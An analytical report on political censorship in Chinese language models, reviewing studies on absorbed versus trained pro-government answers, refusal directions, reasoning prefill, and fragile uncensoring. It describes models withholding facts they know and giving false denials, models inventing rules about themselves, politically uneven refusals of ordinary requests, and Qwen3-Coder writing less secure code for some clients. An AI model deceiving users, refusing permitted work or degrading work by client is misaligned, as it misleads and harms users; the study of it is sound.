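Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters. But people who read answers from some of the models saw the same contrast, marking 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as propaganda and 88% of GLM-4's as accurate. So Alibaba had put much of its political control into these Qwen models, while Zhipu, at least with GLM-4, had not. That fits GLM-5.3 Flash's frank answer on human rights and Zhipu's strict filters.

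The human raters also marked 78% of the answers from a small distilled version of R1 as propaganda, although Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in such models. The two studies used different languages, and Frank's questions were more provocative. DeepSeek built the small model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so its slant in Chinese may come from Alibaba rather than from R1.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the country. Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional, and the gap also appeared among the open-weight models. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the software around them.

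How much a refusal counts as evidence of training therefore depends on where the tester saw it. Ablove and colleagues found that the models themselves wrote fewer than one in twenty of the refusals and blocks recorded in chatbots in March 2025, so a refusal on a chatbot's web page should count for very little. Refusals through a company's API count in part, probably more than half in Kimi K3's case. Pan and Xu's rates, which also come from APIs, may include some stock apologies from filters. Refusals from downloaded weights, run on the tester's own computers, count in full.

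Answers that repeat the official line are much better evidence of control inside the model than refusals are. A filter can delete an answer or substitute a fixed message, but it can't write several paragraphs on internet governance in the government's vocabulary. Most of the slanted answers that Ozerov and Aleph Alpha collected from recent Chinese models must therefore come from the models themselves, although a company's standing instructions to its model could have prompted some of them.

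## Was the behaviour trained in on purpose or absorbed from Chinese text?

When Qwen describes internet governance in the government's vocabulary, a filter can't have written the words. But Alibaba may not have wanted them there either. A model could pick up official answers in three ways:

- Post-training: staff write or rate example answers so that the model learns the official position.
- Data selection: the company chooses what the model reads in pretraining, leaving out critical sources or adding official ones, to get that result.
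- Absorption: the company collects whatever Chinese text it can find, and the state has already censored or scripted much of it.

Post-training and data selection count as value shaping because the developer chose the outcome, while absorbing bias from already censored text does not, even if the model's answers are the same. All three may have affected the same model, since China's standard requires companies to filter their data and suggests safety training, and the Chinese internet is itself censored.

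Whether a behaviour was trained in on purpose or absorbed depends on the company's reasons for choosing its training data. A developer is shaping its model's values on purpose if it drops a news site because the standard forbids its content, but not if it adds a Party newspaper because the prose is clean, although the model may end up with the same views.

### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence for absorption. The experiment Fortune described, in which a model came to call China democratic, is one of its six studies.

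The researchers searched CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from a huge archive of web pages, for wording that they knew came from the state. The dataset's Chinese portion has about 189 million documents. They took the wording from 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and from 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Party's Publicity Department.

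A program compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and counted a match above a set level of overlap. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that level and judged that 86% and 95% of them showed copying, from one document to the other or from a common source. More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

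Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other pages that had picked up the official wording, so a developer that blocked every known site would still keep 88% of the documents. Absorption is therefore easy to believe, because a company would have to work quite hard to avoid it.

The paper also reports that matching documents are about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio compares copied text anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When the researchers searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

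Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows exactly what their models were trained on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised text from Chinese state media. They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases most distinctive of state media and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus reproduced the rest almost exactly for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

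Guessing the endings of unseen phrases is a poor explanation for the results. Official Chinese is formulaic, but the researchers estimate that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the test on 2026 models and found much higher rates of memorisation.

### Adding state text to a model

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media covering similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. Each version received up to 64,000 documents and then the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model that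 had not received the additional pretraining.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made its answers more favourable to Beijing, though to a lesser degree. So a developer that only wanted its model to learn Chinese would probably make its answers somewhat more favourable to the Chinese government. But after 64,000 documents, the version trained on ordinary web text still answered that China is an autocratic state, whereas the version trained on scripted news answered that it is not.

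The experiment probably overstates the effect in a commercial model. Llama 2's original training data included few Chinese sources, and the new ones were added last. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority, urges caution because recently added documents influence a model more. However, the researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1.

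The experiment is also evidence that developers could shape a model's answers by selecting its training data. The researchers needed only a few thousand articles to deliberately produce the effect that a model might otherwise absorb by accident. A developer that wanted friendlier answers could do the same with little effort, and to outsiders its model would look much like one that had absorbed the text from the web.

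The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese. It carried over to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese, and less to Korean. English answers shifted too, but a slant absorbed from Chinese text should be largest in Chinese, which gives a rough way to recognise it.

### The same questions in two languages

Waight and colleagues looked for this signature in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

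AI judges then compared answers from GPT and Claude models and got similar results, including the 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus that Fortune reported. For several models, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea. It is very unlikely that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted this, but one would expect it from models trained on Chinese state media's coverage of friendly governments.

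A second audit used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again favoured China more in Chinese.

The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models answered questions about its rulers in its own language, compared with English. In Messing's rerun on 2026 models, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89 across 38 countries. The researchers say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models.

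This makes a pro-government answer in Chinese very weak evidence of a developer's intention. Claude Opus gave the friendlier answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, presumably without being trained to do so. Even if a deliberately trained model always did the same, seeing one friendlier answer would multiply the odds of deliberate training by only 1/0.882, or about 1.1. With Claude Sonnet as the comparison, the factor would be about 1.5. Many such answers from one model aren't independent evidence either, because they would all come from the same training data.

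A large difference between models could be evidence of intention, because absorption doesn't readily produce one. Waight and colleagues compared Chinese answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and the judge rated R1's as more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. In Messing's rerun, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both Chinese and English, and its English answers contained stock phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". DeepSeek may have trained on a larger share of Chinese text, but it is harder to explain by absorption alone why the favourable answers persist in English.

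### American models and other countries' speech laws

Refusals look like a safer sign of intention, because a model wouldn't pick them up from newspapers, but American models also refuse along political lines. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models by requesting protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. The requests covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers sent them in English from Australia, through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, with the clouds' extra safety filters off.

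The average refusal rates of 34% and 14% hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
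| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Three American models had wider gaps than either DeepSeek model, which shows that a model can protect authoritarian governments from criticism even when its developer has no obligation to them. The gaps are averages over five countries, so they don't show which model was strictest about China.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump and King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five requests about Xi. One refusal included a warning that such material could be illegal in China, though the user was in Australia.

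The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, but its report contains some clues. All six developers tell their users not to break local laws, so a model trained to be careful about illegality might apply Thailand's laws on insulting the king to a request from Brisbane. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four free countries, although Taiwan doesn't enforce laws against criticising its leaders. The model may have learned from its training text that Taiwan is a delicate subject, and general training in caution may then have led it to refuse.

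If so, a refusal can combine a trained habit of declining risky requests with an absorbed sense of what is sensitive. A model could then refuse to write a limerick about a Taiwanese politician even though nobody had decided that such a request was risky.

Similarly, an answer that suits a government may come from concern for the user. The Oversight Board asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest in various places. Among the replies that said no, 133 of 232 (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning when the place was restrictive, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) when it was freer. This difference looks more like a result of harmlessness training than of sympathy for the authorities.

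A model's behaviour can differ from its developer's stated aim. Anthropic says it trains Claude "to be politically even-handed", and Osmonbekov reports that the company claims a 94% score on its own test of this. But Claude Sonnet 4 was far from even-handed about protest flyers, so inferring Anthropic's aims from its refusals would have been a mistake.

However, the American and Chinese models gave different opinions of China. The Oversight Board asked, again in English, whether each government or leader was doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. Among replies that gave a clear answer about China, DeepSeek-V3 was favourable in all 60 and DeepSeek-R1 in 47 of 56, while Claude Sonnet 4 was favourable in 1 of 31 and Grok 4 Fast in 1 of 60. So the American models that declined to write flyers rarely gave favourable answers about Beijing.

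R1 was favourable about Turkey only 2% of the time, so it does not defer to strongmen in general. Deliberate training about China would produce this pattern, and so might absorbing Chinese news, which praises China's leaders far more than Turkey's. Deliberate training explains the results for Cambodia less easily. R1 was favourable about Cambodia 67% of the time and V3 61%, although no Chinese rule requires a chatbot to praise the Cambodian government. Cambodia is a close partner of Beijing, so the models may have absorbed this view from news coverage, or the effects of training about China may have extended to its partners. The samples are small, with at most 60 answers for each pairing of model and country.

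### Evidence of deliberate training

The strongest evidence for deliberate training is that DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave far fewer complete answers in Chinese than R1 did. Both were built on the same V3 model, so Chinese text that V3 had absorbed can't explain the drop. The China Media Project also found that R1-0528 consistently gave template responses on sensitive subjects, using the standard government framing. Training on a limited set of approved answers tends to produce templates, whereas a model that had only absorbed official views would presumably vary its wording more.

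The new answers might have come from further pretraining on official text rather than from post-training, but either would be DeepSeek's choice. They could also be an accidental side effect of its other training, but that side effect would have to have moved the answers in the direction the regulator wanted.

Where the censorship appears also suggests that it was trained in on purpose. If R1 had absorbed its beliefs from Chinese text, they should also affect its summaries and translations of censored articles, but Naseh and colleagues saw censorship only in its answers to direct questions. Likewise, Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models' refusals depended much more on the developer and the topic than on the language of the question.

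The official standard also recommends training models on risky questions, and companies must explain their data and rating rules to inspectors. The regulator can therefore find out how a model acquired its political behaviour, while outside researchers have to infer this from its answers.

### Qwen's list of instructions

In the China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), Alex Colville tried to examine the training directly by getting a model to describe it. He asked Alibaba's Qwen3 about China's international reputation, and it mentioned only good news, such as renewable energy and poverty reduction. Pew Research Center surveys find that views of China are broadly negative but have recently improved.

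Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and someone who runs the model can write the start of that reasoning. Colville wrote an opening that referred to the model's "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and began a numbered list of things to do in every answer. Qwen3 completed the list with instructions to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements, avoid anything negative or critical, give specific examples and write in English. Repeated attempts produced the same list.

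When the United States, Kenya or Belgium replaced China, the list instead called for neutral and objective language. For a question about China's reputation for human rights, the model's instructions to itself were to avoid negative language and any direct reference to Western countries or their standards. For other countries, they were to mention both good and bad points. Colville concludes that Alibaba trained Qwen3 to deliver positive messages about China to an international audience, but acknowledges that the method is still being tested.

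The list is poor evidence of what Alibaba did. The opening sentence already asserts that Qwen3 had fine-tuning about China, and a language model's basic skill is to continue a text plausibly, so a request for rules will produce rules whether or not anyone trained them in. Getting the same list each time shows only that the model was likely to write it. The list also includes an instruction to write in English, which can't be a standing rule for a model that answers in many languages, so Qwen3 evidently composed at least part of the list to suit the question.

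Models sometimes invent rules about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 told the Oversight Board's researchers that it couldn't make flyers targeting world leaders, "regardless of country", and then made flyers targeting several of them. The Board found other models citing policies that didn't seem to exist, and warns that the reasons a model gives for its behaviour don't reliably explain it.

The comparison between countries is more informative, because only the country's name changed. It shows that Qwen3 associates China with praise and Belgium with neutrality, but not how the model acquired that association, since the text a Chinese model is trained on includes official guidance on presenting China well to foreigners. Giving the same opening to an American open-weight reasoning model would be a useful control. If its reasoning also included a plan to be positive about China, the list would mean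 very little.

Another use of the technique gives results that are easier to check. According to the China Media Project, independent researcher Can Rager and David Bau of Northeastern University used it to make R1-0528 list the subjects it must refuse, and got a completely different list in Chinese. Anyone can ask the model about each listed subject and see whether it refuses. Even if the list matched the model's behaviour, it wouldn't prove who put that behaviour there.

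In Colville's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025), Qwen's English answer about China's image was more slanted than its Chinese one. That counts against absorption from Chinese text, which should slant Chinese answers most, but the test used only one question.

### Which explanation fits which behaviour

A flat refusal to answer a plain factual question is the strongest sign of deliberate training, provided the refusal comes from the model and not a filter. American models refuse to write protest flyers, which could lead to someone getting hurt. But in Pan and Xu's results, they almost never refuse to explain who Tank Man was, so ordinary caution combined with training on Chinese text doesn't seem to produce that refusal.

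Answers that follow the official line probably come partly from deliberate training and partly from Chinese text. Absorption is enough to explain a mildly favourable tone in Chinese, which also appears in models whose developers have no reason to want it. It explains less well why DeepSeek's models approve of China's government almost without exception in English, or why R1-0528 fell back on templates. The data already leaned towards the answers the state wanted, so Chinese developers' post-training may have had to do little more than bring those answers out. Training a model to contradict the leanings of its data would be a harder test of their skill.

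Invented facts are the behaviour least likely to be deliberate. In one answer that Pan and Xu collected, a model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, a claim no censor would ask for. Its training data most likely contained almost nothing about him, so it guessed. Either the state had deleted the text before the developer collected it, or the developer filtered it out, and only the developer's filtering is value shaping. Even then, the developer meant to remove the information and did not intend the false answer.

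False denials are best grouped with answers that repeat the official line. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports tests in which Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", and Ernie called investigations of the camps rumours spread by hostile forces. The Chinese government makes the same claims, so a model could have absorbed them from the news or learned them from approved answers. Qwen's denial to Jonathan Hall is harder to explain by gaps in the training text, because the model had just mentioned the 1989 deployment itself. Deliberate training may explain why it took the reference back, but chat models also tend to give way when a user presses them.

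## How firmly is the behaviour held, and what else does it change?

Qwen mentioned the 1989 deployment to Jonathan Hall before denying it, so it had the information in some form. Researchers who look inside censored models, or train them further, often find that the models have the facts, and that fairly modest changes are enough to make them state many of those facts. But official positions have survived in some products that other companies built on Chinese models.

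### Facts that the models withhold

Frank put 32 sensitive questions about China to Zhipu's GLM-Z1 in English, and it gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all of them, including provocative questions about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused questions on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The model could give the answers in English, so missing training data can't explain those refusals.

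*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* measures how much a model withholds. Its researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 for the main test. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored OpenAI model and had a Google model check them. They then asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted how many of the facts the ten replies together stated correctly.

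The smaller of the two, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts. A version trained on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China produced 73%. Those examples can't have taught it about Falun Gong or Xinjiang, so the model must already have had the facts.

Training on ordinary chat examples also helped, as did placing unrelated questions and answers before the sensitive question, but these methods probably don't make the model more honest. The researchers suggest that they impair its ability to hide information. Further training may undo some of what Alibaba trained into Qwen, though the source of the new examples matters. Training on the same chat questions made Qwen less honest when DeepSeek's model had written the answers.

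Three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Two methods that change only the prompt raised their scores considerably. No method got rid of every false answer in any model.

The paper suggests that the censorship training may be weak, or that current frontier models in general may be unable to resist such methods. If the second explanation is right, the results are only weak evidence about Chinese developers in particular. The researchers also preferred questions that sometimes drew a true answer over ones that the models always refused, so the test concentrates on subjects where the control already sometimes failed. They expected that removing refusals from the model would make it easy to get answers to the always-refused questions, but their main results don't test this.

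When the researchers showed a Qwen model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, the Qwen model could tell whether the answer was truthful almost as well as the uncensored OpenAI model could. This makes it unlikely that the Qwen models have simply absorbed the official account as fact. It does not establish that they were lying in the way a person lies, because a model can distinguish true from false without using that ability when it writes a particular answer. When asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, the smaller Qwen model said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

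### Skipping the reasoning

On political questions, DeepSeek's R1 models often leave their reasoning blank and go straight to the reply. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, call this thought suppression. They noticed it while using a program they wrote to list the subjects a model refuses to discuss. The program gets the model to name some forbidden topics, checks whether it refuses requests about them, and uses the confirmed topics to prompt for more.

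The researchers first tried the program on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers have published the 36 types of request they trained it to refuse. The program found about 30 of them, only slightly more than asking the model for a list did. Asking DeepSeek's model for a list did not reveal the Chinese political subjects it refuses, but the program found them. DeepSeek's model refused requests about much the same kinds of illegal activity as Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but those two models refused none of the Chinese political subjects.

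The DeepSeek model in this study is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, so the full R1 may behave differently. Rager and colleagues took equal numbers of its refusals and ordinary answers and checked which ones lacked reasoning (thought suppression). Reasoning was missing from 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals (a precision of 0.60). The model therefore also skipped its reasoning in about 64% of the ordinary answers. Some of those were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer answers that followed the Communist Party's position.

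So a blank reasoning section is a poor predictor of refusal and doesn't do much to cause it. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three, including one about types of tea. They also report that skipping multiplied the model's preference for starting with "Sorry" over "Okay" by about 3.4, which they take as evidence of some causal effect. That number is hard to interpret because the model probably preferred "Okay" to begin with on harmless questions, in which case multiplying the difference would make a refusal less likely.

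Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found the same pattern in three smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on R1's output. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, but on at most 5% of harmful or harmless ones. They refused 25% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, nearly always without reasoning first. They answered another 33% to 44% without reasoning, often in line with the Chinese government's position.

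These refusal rates are far higher than the 0.15% to 0.30% that Naseh and colleagues reported for similar distilled models. The choice of prompts may explain much of the gap. One of Cyberey and Evans's two prompt sets consists of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and models built on Qwen could well refuse them too. The test setup could also matter. Because DeepSeek's models sometimes skip their reasoning, the company recommends that users force them to start it, and a tester who did so would probably see less censorship. DeepSeek presumably gave this advice to improve answers on ordinary tasks, but it would be odd advice if the company cared much about political control over the models people download.

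Cyberey and Evans could also make one of the models reason or stop reasoning by changing its internal activity as it ran. With the suppression reduced, the model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. On Taiwan, it first stated the One China principle, then acknowledged that the matter was complicated, and finally, under the strongest intervention, called Taiwan an independent nation. That intervention may have pushed the model past what it would say without political training, so the last answer can't safely be treated as the model's real view.

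A model that reasons before answering can still follow the official line. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, the full R1's reasoning about Taiwan included the instruction to "accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". R1 failed all ten benchmark questions in both Chinese and English, while the older DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese. Ten questions is a small sample, but making R1 reason first would do little to change its answers if the reasoning already contains the approved one.

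### What a single direction implies

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for prompts that it answers. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that tracks refusal. If removing that direction stops the refusals, they depend on a small, separable part of the model that reacts to certain subjects but leaves the model's knowledge of them intact. Anyone with the weights could then easily turn the behaviour off. If the behaviour instead depended on most of what the model does, removing it should damage other abilities.

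Cyberey and Evans found such a direction for refusing harmful requests in eight open-weight models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and 01.AI. Pushing against it cut the refusal rate to below 10% in most of the models, and pushing along it made six refuse nearly all of a set of ordinary requests. Shallow refusal mechanisms are therefore common in American models too, so finding one in a Chinese model doesn't show that its developer was unusually careless.

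*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which searched automatically for differences between models, also found an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. That suggests political control takes a fairly compact form in models from at least two companies.

Frank compared the direction for politically sensitive subjects with the direction for harmful requests in five models. In the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and 01.AI, the two were almost at right angles, so it should be possible to change one without disturbing the other. In the early layers of Zhipu's GLM-4, the similarity was at first 0.93, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It fell to 0.16, with an error range that included zero, when Frank used a broader set of political questions.

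The separation does not show that developers added political control as a system of its own, because Microsoft's and 01.AI's models have it too, and neither shows much sign of political censorship. Right angles may be normal for any two unrelated subjects.

Frank's data do not support his claim that removing the political direction eliminates censorship in three of the four models he tested. Human coders rated 17 of those three models' 32 answers accurate after the removal, up from 15, and evasions that served the Party fell from six to four. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Two of the three models, GLM-4 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, also had little propaganda to remove.

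Removing the direction had a much stronger effect on the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, which stopped refusing but also got its facts wrong. It wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that in Alibaba's model the sensitivity of a subject was tied to knowledge of it. Some of the damage may have come from the strength of the intervention, since 19% of the answers were incoherent. Whatever the cause, removing the direction damaged the model's answers as well as stopping its refusals, which is evidence against the idea that refusal works like a simple switch.

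A refusal direction also doesn't capture answers that repeat the official line. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers published versions of its model without the refusals. *Guided Intelligence*, a February 2026 China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that those versions still steered readers towards the government's view. Switching off refusals is therefore a weak test of how deep the political training goes, especially in newer models that rarely refuse.

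### What other developers inherit

A company that builds on an open-weight model usually trains it further for its own language or business. If the political behaviour is shallow, this training might remove it by accident, and sometimes it does.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025) counted 19 models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025, as reported in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*. They tested four of the Qwen-based models, 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. The 300 test questions came from a practice test that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help companies prepare for the official assessment. A program searched the replies for phrases that signal refusal or reservation, such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

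| Models | Refused or expressed reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% |
| 4 Japanese models built on Qwen | 11.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% |

Refusal rates varied widely among the four Japanese models. Two never refused, one refused 11% of the time and one 35.7%, which is close to the Chinese average. One model replied that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China", and another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal, violent and destructive. These replies are much clearer signs of inheritance than the refusals, because many of the questions ask for help with things that a cautious American model might also decline, such as spreading false information to win support for a cause. One Llama model, for example, refused 21.3% of the time.

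All four models had gone through further pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone doesn't explain why two showed no censorship. Ito and Takaguchi don't name the models. Those two may have started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had not yet trained as an assistant, which would have left little censorship to remove. The researchers asked every question in Chinese and told the models to answer in Chinese. Japanese customers would mostly write in Japanese, so the test may overstate how much censorship they see.

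Colville and colleagues, whose work a Swedish state agency funded, did test models in their customers' languages. They tried models from ten companies, some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. They repeatedly asked a Qwen2.5-based model from the Japanese company Abeja, in Japanese, about human rights in Xinjiang, and it eventually replied in Chinese. One reply said that Alibaba Cloud had developed the model and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Abeja had received 100 million yen (about $647,000) from Japan's economy ministry to develop AI models.

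The Malaysian assistant NurAI, which Zetrix built on DeepSeek-V3 for Muslim users, gave a balanced answer in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", the answer was that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Colville and colleagues think that typos make the model revert to its original training. That is possible, but they tried each question only three times, and these models' answers can vary between attempts anyway. A test with many typos on many subjects would settle the question.

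Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking varied more obviously with how it was deployed. The downloadable version, without internet access, closely followed the government's narratives on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's website could search the web, and gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, using sources such as Human Rights Watch. Colville and colleagues think the search results made the difference, though Moonshot also gives the hosted model additional training. If they are right, what a model has just read can override the official line it was trained to follow. That would make political training less dependable, but a company that connected Kimi to a narrower set of sources might also get much less balanced answers.

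Some developers seem to have adapted these models to their own governments' sensitivities. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5 described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when Colville and colleagues asked in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. The university may have trained the model to do this, which would show that a university can exert this type of control. Or Qwen's tendency to defend Beijing may have extended to another government, which would show that Alibaba's training had effects the company had no reason to want.

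The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on answers written by DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities." CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the replies.

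CTGT did nothing specifically to remove the censorship. Its training data concentrated on financial reasoning, so it probably contained few political answers. That is consistent with Aleph Alpha's suggestion that Nvidia's Nemotron had picked up the party line from a few thousand DeepSeek and Qwen records, if those records were closer to politics. The behaviour a new model inherits may depend mostly on the model it starts from and the subjects the borrowed answers cover. CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish a mechanism. It also sells customised models to financial firms, which have been reluctant to use models derived from Chinese ones.

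### Removing the controls on purpose

Companies that set out to remove the political behaviour report much larger changes. These are their own measurements of models they have released:

| Company | Model | Its test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 87% censored | 4% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 questions of its own | 47% censored, biased or propaganda | 4% |
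| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 questions on seven kinds of values | 22% propaganda | 1% |

Interpretic AI's result is the most striking, because the questions came from Pan and Xu's published list. Censored answers fell from 98 to four. But as *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out, Interpretic AI describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code.

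Interpretic AI warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. Frank found that Qwen3-8B, once it stopped refusing, wrote about Pearl Harbor, and a judge that looked only for censorship might pass such an answer. The modified model should therefore be tested for factual accuracy on the same 113 questions, which would show how much knowledge it lost in the edit.

The best independent test of an attempt to remove the censorship was done on R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained for that purpose by the American AI search company Perplexity. Rager and colleagues ran their topic-finding program on its 70-billion-parameter version. In the usual number format, the model refused none of ten sensitive Chinese subjects. When they stored its weights in 8 bits per number, a common way to save memory, it refused all ten. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model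 skipped its reasoning and apologised, as DeepSeek's original would.

Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version, but one of its engineers confirmed to the researchers that its public service had been running the compressed one. The problem was fixed by 8 April 2025.

Rounding the weights can't have added any knowledge of Chinese politics. Perplexity's retraining had probably changed the weights only slightly, so rounding blurred the change enough for DeepSeek's behaviour to return. So the new behaviour was fragile too. A later technical step can undo training without anybody noticing, whether a company wants its model to speak freely about Tiananmen or to stay silent. The companies' own figures in the table don't show whether their changes would survive compression.

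### Side effects in unrelated work

Political training could also change how a model behaves on questions that aren't about politics. Some of the known side effects are mild. For example, when Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on Taiwan, its censorship spread to other sensitive subjects.

The code that the models write is a more serious concern. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when requests contained words politically sensitive in China. A year later, Hirundo reported something similar for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, with user registration, login and storage for private text, and changed only the sentence in the instructions that named the client.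 It then attacked the apps and counted an app as exploitable if at least one standard attack succeeded.

When the client was an American defence contractor, 70% of the apps were exploitable, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. Apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group were 28% more likely than those for a neutral client to let any logged-in user read everyone's private data. Even when the model was told to write secure code, 74% of the American contractor's apps were exploitable, compared with 59% of the neutral client's.

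Hirundo's statistical tests indicate that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, Hirundo first tried 11 tasks in a small sample and then studied the one with the clearest gap. A gap that holds up over many repetitions is probably real for that task, but the other ten may show little or none. Hirundo also chose the American contractor and the Hong Kong group as extreme cases, so a typical American client might see a smaller effect.

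The test can't show that anyone at Alibaba wanted worse code for American clients, and Hirundo says so. Small models write a lot of vulnerable code for everyone, and about a third of the neutral client's apps also leaked private data. The extra risk could be an accidental result of political training, if training a model to treat certain people as a problem also makes it less careful when working for them. It could also come from ordinary training text, because code that mentions American defence contractors may appear more often in security exercises, where the flaws are deliberate, and a model could learn to imitate it.

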